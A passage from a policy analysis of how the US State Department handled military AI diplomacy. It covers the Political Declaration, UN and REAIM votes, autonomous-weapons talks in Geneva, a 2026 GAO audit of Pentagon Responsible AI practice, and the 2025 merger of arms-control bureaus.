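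The groups had a year to gather views before a second plenary in 2025. A senior State Department official said the aim was to keep governments focused on the subject and build "practical capacity". Dean said this meant the capacity to follow the rules. When a journalist asked whether Southeast Asian countries had requested help adopting military AI, he said the effort was not meant to build any particular technical capability.

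It is hard to tell what the groups achieved. They do not seem to have issued a testing standard, a model legal review or a progress report. At a UN side event, endorsing states advertised the declaration as a source of "concrete solutions", but UN Web TV's summary mentions only expert exchanges, shared practices and capacity-building. Stewart thought closed meetings were valuable because governments could discuss their difficulties there. The delegates may have learned much from one another, and Johnson said allied governments had welcomed the open sharing of the toolkit. But the private exchanges gave outsiders no way to check whether anyone was keeping the declaration's promises.

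### How the process stopped

The second plenary apparently never took place. The process stopped with the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Bruun and colleagues' detailed review of that year is consistent with this, as it records no meetings under the declaration and mentions it only as one of the initiatives in a report by the UN secretary-general. Some governments had expected the work to continue, and Israel wrote in 2025 that it looked forward to attending the plenary.

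In 2025, the Trump administration told the UN that the United States had created a forum based on the declaration, called the ten measures "foundational", and reported the 58 endorsements. But in the same submission it warned against "ill-conceived restrictions", said a new UN regulatory process would be inappropriate, and offered the declaration as an alternative to regulation.

That October, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) again claimed the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI, this time without mentioning the declaration. The omission proves little, since the statement was short and also covered cyberattacks and treaty compliance.

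The United States seems to have stopped convening the endorsing states without withdrawing its own endorsement. It had no need to withdraw, because the declaration is not legally binding and there were no more meetings to attend. The bureau that had run the process ceased to exist that July in the merger that DiNanno later defended to the Senate. The merger may have made the work harder to restart, but Just Security attributes the halt to the new administration rather than to the reorganization.

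Some endorsers also signed a new non-binding text at the REAIM summit in February 2026. Thirty-five governments signed it, without the United States, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. ThePrint lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories.

### Did endorsement change what militaries do?

No clear case has emerged of a government endorsing the declaration and then citing it as the reason for starting to review AI weapons or publishing a policy on them. Without a common format or deadline for reporting, it is difficult even to say which endorsing states have failed to report.

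Governments could use their 2025 UN submissions to describe what they had done. Israel repeated the declaration almost word for word on legal reviews, appropriate care and oversight by senior officials, but left out rigorous testing, training, auditable records and the ability to shut a system down. Israel introduced its list as a selection, so the omissions may not be significant. The submission describes what states should do and does not report what Israeli forces have done.

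Ukraine listed the declaration among several texts it had supported and warned that rushing immature AI into weapons, especially AI that identifies targets badly, could kill more civilians. But it described no tests or reviews of its own. Both governments were answering a general UN request for views on military AI, not reporting on the declaration, so they may have done more than they described.

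The timing of changes in NATO countries makes it hard to credit them to the declaration, especially in the United States, whose own policies supplied most of the text. Two of the policies that the United States cited to the UN in 2024 as evidence of its commitment to responsible use came after the declaration's launch: a 2023 strategy on data and AI, and the toolkit. But the Pathway had already directed the Pentagon to work on tools for applying its principles. The declaration may have made the older policies harder to drop, but this is difficult to test because the Pentagon might have kept them anyway.

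### The 2026 audit of the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI policies. It published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on October 14, 2026. GAO compared the Pentagon's practices with the Pentagon's own guidance, not with the declaration. But much of the declaration came from that guidance, so the results also suggest how well the United States follows the advice it gave other governments.

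According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The projects included target recognition and a system to see through camouflage. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. Ten cases can't show how common any problem is, and the survey relied on what respondents said about their own projects.

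Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for implementing Responsible AI. Four had not identified operational risks. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. The declaration calls for testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to detect unintended behavior, which is hard without some monitoring.

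Written provisions for oversight looked stronger. Nine of the ten had at least begun to establish oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, summarized officials as saying that projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. The survey does not show that four of the systems were unsafe, because a project with no matching requirement may still have had good tests.

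The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance that the military services and defense agencies are responsible for following. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the officer's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The 2022 Pathway set out 64 lines of work, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon had also not completed an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. Until it knows who belongs to that workforce, it will struggle to show that the right people have the training the declaration calls for.

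Some of this began before the change of president. A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, and did not meet again until August 2025. GAO linked the gap to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four of the surveyed organizations said collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the pause.

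In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that stressed speed. It said that Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. This makes the Pentagon's approach more permissive but does not contradict the declaration, which leaves lawful uses open. Most of the survey answers predate the strategy, so they don't show its effect.

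The audit also cannot show whether the declaration improved American practice, because there is no comparable survey from before 2023 and the policies GAO checked would have existed without the declaration. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but officials told the auditors that the Responsible AI division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a restructuring.

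## Did the department's position survive a change of president?

Only part of it survived. Under both President Biden and President Trump, the United States opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and presented its own practice as the standard for other militaries. Under Biden it also supported non-binding talks on military AI, inside and outside the UN. Since January 2025 it has mostly voted against such talks, declined to endorse their results, or stayed away.

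The State Department faced nearly the same questions under a new president, so comparing its positions before and after the change is a rough test of whether an arms-control office follows its mission, its president or the chance of an agreement. The test is only rough because the questions shifted a little and the July 2025 merger also changed the department.

### Two resolutions on military AI

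In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, took the subject of military AI to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. The United States voted for that year's resolution but against its successor a year later, as Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from early design to decommissioning. It encouraged governments to hold exchanges on responsible use, "including within the United Nations", and asked the secretary-general to collect their views in a report. The preamble mentioned the risk of an arms race and the need for safeguards relating to human judgment and control over the use of force.

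The secretary-general's report came out in the summer of 2025 and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, according to Just Security. The 2025 resolution arranged only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments could discuss the report, proposals for norms and possible next steps, and it asked the UN's disarmament office to write a summary of the discussions.

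The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5 on November 6. The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

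In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution might lead to centralized global control over the technology and over American forces, and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegation also called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI, on the grounds that its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and the first to adopt ethical principles for AI. It welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN".

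The delegation objected mainly to where the three days of talks might lead, and it had some grounds for this. Just Security also suggested that the exchanges could lead to a formal UN working group. But no other NATO member voted against the resolution or abstained, although several have advanced militaries that a UN process could constrain. The difference between the two texts therefore can't explain the American vote by itself. The administration also accepted some UN discussion of new technology. In the same statement, it joined the consensus on a resolution about cybersecurity talks, though it complained about their possible cost and about references to gender.

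### AI in nuclear command

In the same session, Mexico introduced a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. It called for humans to keep control and oversight of these systems until governments eliminate all nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The United States voted no, but so did Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan must therefore have abstained.

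The vote is poor evidence that American policy changed. Britain and France accept human control but still opposed the resolution, perhaps because it covered whole communications systems as well as the decision to launch, and tied the demand for human control to abolishing nuclear weapons. The Assembly had not voted on this subject under Biden, and his administration might well have opposed the resolution too.

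### Three REAIM summits

The REAIM documents make a better comparison, because each is non-binding and all three came from the same series of summits.

| Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on February 5, 40 by February 26, 45 by July | Did not | Did not |

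The first two totals and the February 26 figure come from RSIS, and the last is the number of governments listed in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

The Pathways contains little that the United States had not already asked of others. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, operator training and robust testing. Governments would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn. Most of this resembles the Political Declaration. The Pathways also omitted human control over nuclear weapons, which had been China's main objection to the Blueprint, but China still did not endorse the Pathways.

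REAIM is also outside the UN. Three months after the American delegation said it would welcome engagement there, the United States sent a much smaller team to A Coruña than to Seoul and endorsed nothing. This is stronger evidence than the UN vote that the department's position changed, because neither the forum nor the text's legal status can explain why the United States held back.

Support for the Pathways fell for other reasons too. Eighty-five countries attended. Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about US-European relations had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves more than their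 adversaries do.

### Geneva in June and New York in the autumn

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not take part in the Geneva exchanges of June 15 to 17, 2026. Less than two years earlier, the United States had voted to encourage the UN Secretariat to organize "a series of exchanges on this topic".

Much of the discussion was about American practice. Experts described the Maven Smart System, which had helped US forces identify targets in Iran between February and April. Many participants worried that such tools leave commanders too little time for judgment. No American officials were there to describe the testing and training behind the system.

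Participants at the meeting considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful. Russia's representative flatly opposed any binding measure. The meeting produced nothing close to the centralized control that the United States had warned about. South Korea's ambassador suggested that the General Assembly discuss follow-up steps in the fall.

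The First Committee met again that autumn. On October 29 the United States alone voted against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, while 178 governments voted for it, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report. The committee had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, including in the Trump administration's first autumn. American opposition to UN disarmament texts was evidently still growing in 2026 and extended well beyond AI.

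Opposition to the committee's work on autonomous weapons remained rare. In December 2025 the United States was one of only six governments in the full Assembly to vote against a resolution urging the Geneva expert group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that 163 states supported the 2026 text, nearly as many as the 164 that voted in favour the year before.

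The UN split quite differently over non-military AI. On November 25, 2026, the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Both the European Union and the United States objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so opposition to a larger UN role in AI does not always reflect Trump's influence.

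### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The clearest continuity is in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 the convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

In September 2020, during Trump's first term, American diplomats were already telling the expert group on autonomous weapons to rely on national good practice. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) recommended that governments review the legality of new weapons and that forces use them in line with their training and doctrine. In March 2023, under Biden, a State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that trying to negotiate a binding instrument amid deep disagreement "is likely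 to fail". The spokesperson wanted the group to first clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons, and said it could "responsibly develop" a treaty only after that.

The new administration kept working in the group. The United States submitted a paper on autonomy in 2025, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States argued that year that human control and judgment were useful guidance but not existing legal requirements. It also says existing law is sufficient, but if that law does not require human control, applying it more carefully will not guarantee human control.

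A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin (2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*) that the American position had hardened over the six months before September 2026 and that Washington now wanted something closer to guidelines. That would place the change more than a year after Trump took office. The United States formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the draft. One diplomat saw this as a genuine effort to reach consensus.

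The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, the last day of the final session under its mandate. The Washington Post later reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). 谭's summary of the same article for China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the two countries cut language on ethics and on making systems "predictable" and "reliable". They made these cuts in a closed meeting, to which each had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

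American diplomats were removing "reliable" from an international text although it was one of the Pentagon's own principles for AI.

The convention's parties met in November to decide what should follow. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year, and a clear majority supported a plan to finish one by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the plan on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the conference agreed to continue the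 talks until 2028 without committing anyone to binding rules.

Løvold, who works for an organization that supports a treaty, holds both the United States and Russia responsible and thinks each got the veto it wanted. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats speaking to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the US delegates had been looking for a statement that everyone could accept. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States wanted an agreement with no binding commitment, while Russia resisted even wording about negotiating one.

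Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, France and Germany shared the American preference for a non-binding agreement, the Guardian reported, although France and Germany had joined 50 states in October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate. A different president would probably have faced the same Russian veto and might have accepted much the same result. But the September deletions are harder to attribute to long-standing policy, because the Biden administration had promoted similar safeguards.

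### The department or the president?

Between late 2024 and early 2026, the United States switched its vote on military AI and declined to endorse a REAIM document that resembled its own declaration. Political direction best explains these changes. The United States cited no new evidence that either process was harmful, and in its official explanation it attributed the policy to the Trump administration by name.

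Some of the behavior also fits the idea that officials pursue agreements for their own sake. The American diplomats in Geneva lobbied other capitals and stayed through the night for a text that contained very little. But officials who mainly wanted signatures would have found it easier to endorse the Pathways. The White House apparently left them some room to negotiate in Geneva and almost none on the Pathways.

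It is harder to judge whether career staff still favored limits, since any who argued for attending the June exchanges did so in private. The department opposed a treaty through three administrations, but that shows little about what its staff believed. The Pentagon wanted to keep its freedom to develop autonomous weapons, so officials at State could have opposed a treaty out of conviction or because they expected to lose an argument with the Pentagon.

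The practical result is the same for outsiders who want the bureaus as allies. The bureaus publicly supported talks on military AI only while the president wanted the talks.

### The Pentagon's strategy and the case for leaving

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy came out on January 9, 2026, four weeks before the summit in A Coruña. It allows "any lawful use" of AI and proposes to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The Biden-era Pathway also had speed as a goal, but it was entirely about responsible AI.

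The strategy and the diplomacy rest on the same argument, that existing law is the only limit American forces need. That argument is weaker if the administration doesn't take international law seriously. Just Security quotes Trump's remark that he does not "need international law", and notes that the new National Defense Strategy calls the rules-based international order a "cloud-castle" abstraction. The president's remark gives other governments less reason to accept American practice as a substitute for a treaty, though it doesn't change what military lawyers must review.

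Defenders of the administration can reply that a country may leave a forum without lowering its standards. Attendance doesn't prove restraint either, since Russia attended the June exchanges and opposed every binding measure. UN talks are also slow. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn warn that negotiations on binding rules could become detached from what militaries are already doing. They argue that militaries mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, which requires practical cooperation such as training and sharing good practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the United States prefers to let each state apply its own controls under existing law, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

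Horowitz and Kahn do not defend the American withdrawal, however. They want middle powers to keep REAIM going and perhaps take over the practical help that the declaration's meetings were meant to provide. The United States had run those meetings itself, outside the UN, but let them stop, so the offer to cooperate elsewhere has produced little in public. The main exception came in November 2026, when American officials said that Trump and President Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. A private understanding between the two strongest AI powers could matter more than dozens of signatures from countries with little military AI, but the two governments announced no commitment that others could check.

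The best test of the defense is the update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Trump ordered the update in June 2026 and set a 90-day deadline, but the government had not published it by late September. The 2023 version requires human judgment over the use of force and contains several provisions like those American diplomats helped delete in Geneva. If the new version keeps them, the administration can fairly say it was protecting its right to set its own rules, but if the Pentagon drops them too, the diplomats were clearing the way for looser rules at home.

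## How did reorganization change who handles AI?

Until July 2025, ADS was the State Department's main bureau for military AI, and it tried to reach agreement on norms that would cover every military, including the American one. That work has probably passed to ET, a new bureau set up to counter adversaries' use of technology. The T family grew by taking in bureaus that fight terrorism and drug trafficking, but layoffs closed at least two of the offices that worked on disarmament and nonproliferation.

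### Three offices for AI before 2025

Under President Biden, ADS handled military AI. According to Kimball's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (2025), the bureau dated from 2010, when the Obama administration renamed an older verification bureau AVC and moved several offices into it from ISN. The later change from AVC to ADS replaced "verification and compliance" in the title with "deterrence and stability". This made no obvious difference to the AI work, since the bureau launched the Political Declaration under the old name and ran the first plenary under the new one. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* places AI in the bureau's Office of Emerging Security Challenges, which also covered space security, missile defense cooperation, the polar regions and stability in cyberspace.

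The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) had a broader and less military mandate. *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the first Trump administration approved a bureau for cybersecurity and emerging technology in January 2021, and that Secretary of State Antony Blinken then reviewed its duties. CDP opened in 2022 and reported to the deputy secretary of state, outside the T family.

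In January 2023 the department added a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose office coordinated policy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The envoy was also outside the T family, so even when the arms-control bureaus were most active on AI, they controlled only part of the department's AI policy.

### What moved in 2025

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the reorganization on April 22, 2025. Kimball reports that the plan would cut the department's bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and its US-based staff by 15 percent. In July the department merged ADS and ISN into ACN, under one assistant secretary instead of two. It also added ET to the T family and moved the counterterrorism bureau and the narcotics and law enforcement bureau there. Political-Military Affairs remained in the T family.

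The department closed the technology envoy's office in the same month. In its notice to Congress, it assigned the envoy's functions to CDP, which moved under the under secretary for economic growth. Senator Angus King had helped lead the commission that first proposed CDP. In Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*, he warned that focusing the bureau mainly on economic issues would reduce its authority on national security and contradict the law Congress wrote for it.

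The current division of labor is close to what King feared. According to a 2026 State Department job notice, a CDP office still formulates American foreign policy on AI. But DiNanno told the Senate that ET leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security.

| Subject | Before July 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Norms for military AI | ADS | Probably ET |
| General foreign policy on AI | Technology envoy and CDP | CDP |
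| Adversaries' malicious use of AI | No bureau devoted to it | ET |
| Arms-control negotiation and compliance | ADS | ACN |
| Nonproliferation | ISN | ACN |

The department formally notified Congress of ET's creation on a Friday in March 2026, eight months after the reorganization took effect. The White House asked Congress the same day to keep AI laws "minimally burdensome" and not to create a new AI regulator, according to ABC Audio's *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* (2026).

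A career diplomat, Anny Vu, leads the bureau. It has five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. At the launch, the department did not disclose the bureau's budget or staff size, or explain how the bureau would work with agencies that already handle cybersecurity.

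Some early reporting on ET is out of date. Nextgov/FCW reported in April 2025 that the department's intelligence bureau would move under ET, but DiNanno's 2026 account of the T family doesn't include that bureau.

In October 2026 the department ordered staff to write "super intelligence" instead of AI in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. The change may soon make the names harder to follow. The order exempts legal language and historical records, so the declaration should keep its title.

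### Layoffs and money

On July 11, 2025, the State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers in domestic jobs. According to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025), nearly 3,000 people in all were to leave as part of the reorganization, the rest presumably by retiring or resigning. The department has not published separate figures for the arms-control bureaus, so the evidence about them comes mostly from people who left.

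Mark Goodman, a scientist who had retired that February after thirty years in nuclear policy, listed some of the losses in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025). The department eliminated its office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy, which Goodman and others had not expected. It also closed a coordination office in ISN that had led work on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) printed an account by a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who lost their job that day and had managed nonproliferation programs worth more than $50 million.

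Goodman, a strong critic of the layoffs, only suspects that they reflect a distaste for arms control. Whatever the motive, losing the disarmament office matters for AI because that office guided American work in the UN's disarmament bodies. Four months after the layoffs, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI in one of those bodies, the First Committee. The layoffs don't explain the vote, which followed the administration's declared policy, but they left fewer experienced people to argue for a different policy.

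The cuts also reached the offices that handled AI outside the T family. Staff had expected the technology envoy's experts to move to CDP, but one official told FedScoop that most of the subject-matter experts lost their jobs. Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked for the envoy, saw some sense in merging overlapping technology offices. But in FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*, Walker called it surprising that the department laid off AI teams while the White House was calling AI a priority. A spokesperson replied that the department had designed the cuts to preserve core functions and that many of the closed offices were outdated or duplicated others.

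The budget figures show little about arms control. DiNanno told the Senate that the T family had a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion, of which almost $9 billion was foreign assistance, including money for foreign militaries, peacekeeping, and police and anti-drug programs. Only the remainder, a little over $100 million if DiNanno's rounding is close, pays for "diplomatic engagement". All five bureaus share that money, and DiNanno gave no separate figure for ACN.

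Negotiating costs little compared with arming and training other countries' forces, so arms control would be a small part of this total in any year. We therefore can't tell from the $9.1 billion whether the administration spends more or less on arms control than before. Staff totals have the same limitation. Schwartz and Wier calculated that the plan would double the T family's staff from its fiscal year 2024 level, but the increase came from moving the counterterrorism and narcotics bureaus into it.

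### Who inherited the Political Declaration?

The department does not seem to have announced which office is now responsible for the declaration. ET is the most likely, because DiNanno lists space, cyberspace and AI among its responsibilities, and all three had belonged to ADS's Office of Emerging Security Challenges.

Representative Keith Self also included lethal autonomous weapons among the challenges that ET focuses on, in opening remarks that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published as *Europe Subcommittee Chairman Self Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026). H.R. 5247, a bill Self had introduced the previous September, would assign ET both these weapons and the military uses of AI.

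ACN has a weaker claim. It is the formal successor to ADS, and under Self's bill it would deal with compliance with arms-control "agreements or commitments". "Commitments" could cover a non-binding text like the declaration. The two bureaus might divide the work, with ET following the technology and ACN tracking what governments promised.

DiNanno described both bureaus at length to the Senate without mentioning the declaration under either. It is also unclear whether the staff who had organized the 2024 plenary and its working groups moved to ET, took other jobs or lost theirs in July. Since the meetings had already stopped, an office could be formally responsible for the declaration without anyone spending much time on it.

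### From shared norms to adversaries' threats

ADS and ET have different jobs. In a State Department briefing (2024), Paul Dean of ADS described leading a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam to discuss military AI. He wanted a framework of responsible behavior "governing how states will begin to use" the technology. The United States is one of those states, so the norms covered its own forces, though most of the norms repeated Pentagon policy.

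According to a 2026 State Department job notice, ET's purpose is to anticipate and respond to national security challenges from "adversary use of new technologies". In ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, officials named Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups as adversaries. DiNanno said the bureau promotes American AI security as the international "gold standard" and penalizes adversaries who misuse AI. He described its broader aim as "maintaining and advancing U.S. global power".

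If an American targeting system had mistaken a civilian convoy for a military one, officials working on the declaration would have had a reason to ask the Pentagon how it had tested the system, because other endorsing states would probably ask them. Under ET's stated task, such a failure would matter mainly if an adversary had caused it or could exploit it. ET's officials could still ask about testing, but the public description of their job doesn't require them to.

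On paper, this is a change from a mixture of restraint and advantage to advantage alone. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the declaration restrained the United States only weakly and ADS also helped allies field missile defenses. Countering misuse is also valuable in itself, since people who fear catastrophic AI want governments to stop terrorists from using it to build weapons. ET could also find that some threats are easier to reduce through rules that bind everyone, including the United States.

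Self's bill is slightly broader than DiNanno's description. It would have ET's assistant secretary mitigate threats "resulting from military applications of emerging technologies", without limiting these to applications by adversaries. If the bill became law, an official could rely on that wording to discuss the dangers of American systems.

Outside experts disagreed about what ET would do. Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, told Computer Weekly that placing it under the arms-control under secretary meant treating AI, cyberattacks and space as strategic issues alongside nuclear weapons. David Small, a board member of another company, expected its early work to lean toward sanctions and treaty-writing because experienced diplomats were running it. So far the officials who run or oversee ET have talked much more about imposing penalties than about treaties.

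ACN also has a task that would use AI as a tool rather than limit it. DiNanno said its staff were trying to build the AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention that President Trump called for at the UN in September 2025. A working system would address part of the American objection to the 2001 inspection protocol and might make real limits easier to enforce.

### What the 2005 merger did to expertise

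State has merged its arms-control and nonproliferation offices before. After ACDA's abolition in 1999, the department had separate bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation, and in 2000 it added one for verification and compliance at Congress's insistence. In 2004 the department's inspector general found unclear authority, unproductive competition and uneven workloads among the three. He recommended merging the arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced the merger in July 2005. The department created the merged bureau, ISN, on September 13, while at least one senator, Joseph Biden, was still asking it to wait, as Boese reported in *State Department Announces Reorganization*.

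The best evidence on the results is GAO's *State Department* (2009), an audit that compared the bureaus before and after.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, later ISN | 314 | 291 |
| Positions in the verification bureau | 126 | 143 |
| Staff in the most senior ranks, all bureaus | 91 | 100 |
| Foreign Service positions, all bureaus | 48 | 43 |
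| Vacant Foreign Service positions | 8 | 12 |

Total staffing fell only from 440 positions to 434, but the department lost experienced people. The office that dealt with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the UN's nuclear inspectors lost nine of its 14 staff. In fiscal year 2006, 12 percent of ISN's civil servants retired or left, compared with an average of about 8 percent across the department. Only two Foreign Service officers in ISN won promotions between 2006 and 2008, which gave ambitious diplomats another reason to work elsewhere.

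As evidence of efficiency, a senior official who helped run the merger told GAO that the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia had gone from 22 people in three offices to four people in one. Within a few years the United States was negotiating New START. The department concluded that treaty in 2010, so it can rebuild or borrow lost capacity when a president wants an agreement. But a cut that looks efficient under one president can leave the next with very few specialists.

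GAO blamed much of the trouble on how the department carried out the merger. The department followed only one of eight good practices for reorganizations, partly followed two, and did not follow the other five. Political appointees, including Christopher Ford, who later led ISN, at first ran the process without any career officials. Employees had to state which jobs they wanted before seeing the final job descriptions.

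The Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok* argues that the bureaus had been fighting mainly because Under Secretary Bolton encouraged two of them to intrude on the third, and that the department mistook this leadership problem for a structural one. The new panel then passed over experienced civil servants for leading posts. The article favors the old nonproliferation bureau, but GAO's figures support its claim that expertise suffered. GAO also found that employees still complained of overlapping duties, which the merger was supposed to remove.

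In 2009 the department promised to adopt GAO's practices for future reorganizations. The 2025 layoffs suggest it did not follow them closely. Some staff in the science cooperation office, which was closing, handed their work to colleagues in other units, then learned that the department was laying off some of those colleagues too.

### Will the merged bureaus be weaker or stronger?

Kimball, citing current and former officials, expects the reorganization to weaken the department's arms-control work. With one assistant secretary instead of two and a busier under secretary, senior officials will have less time for each subject. Layoffs and retirements could also remove specialists that decision-makers across the government rely on. Kimball wrote before the July layoffs, and the loss of the multilateral disarmament office confirms at least part of his forecast.

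DiNanno says that ADS and ISN were often at odds and that their work is now "integrated, aligned, and complementary". Schwartz and Wier partly agree. They point out that both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, and that the division was hard to explain to foreign diplomats.

Speaking to the House committee, Self praised the merger for uniting the team that negotiates treaties with the team that works on verifying them. This example is less convincing because the Obama administration had already combined those functions when it created AVC in 2010. Senator Richard Lugar opposed combining them at the time, according to Kimball.

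As evidence that the merger succeeded, DiNanno mostly cited nuclear energy agreements, blocked shipments and visa denials, which more than doubled in 2025 and mainly affected Chinese nationals. These may be useful, but most fall within ISN's old work. They don't show that the bureau has become better at negotiating limits. DiNanno also said officials were talking to other nuclear powers about arms control, but gave no details.

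Schwartz and Wier were the most hopeful of the outside observers. They thought a larger T family could gain influence in a department where regional bureaus usually win. The under secretary could, for example, offer a country police training or weapons in return for action on nonproliferation. They also thought ET could improve coordination on AI. But they said both would depend on resources, including a bigger staff for the under secretary and better recruitment from the Foreign Service. The layoffs came less than a month after they published. The under secretary now controls more money and programs but probably has fewer specialists to decide what to ask for in arms control.

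Even a well-staffed bureau needs a president who wants to use it. John Wolf, who led the nonproliferation bureau from 2001 to 2004, told reporters in 2005 that "where the deck chairs are" mattered less than who the captain was. The declaration's history supports his view, because American enthusiasm for its meetings ended when the administration changed, several months before the department abolished ADS.

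### The fate of H.R. 5247

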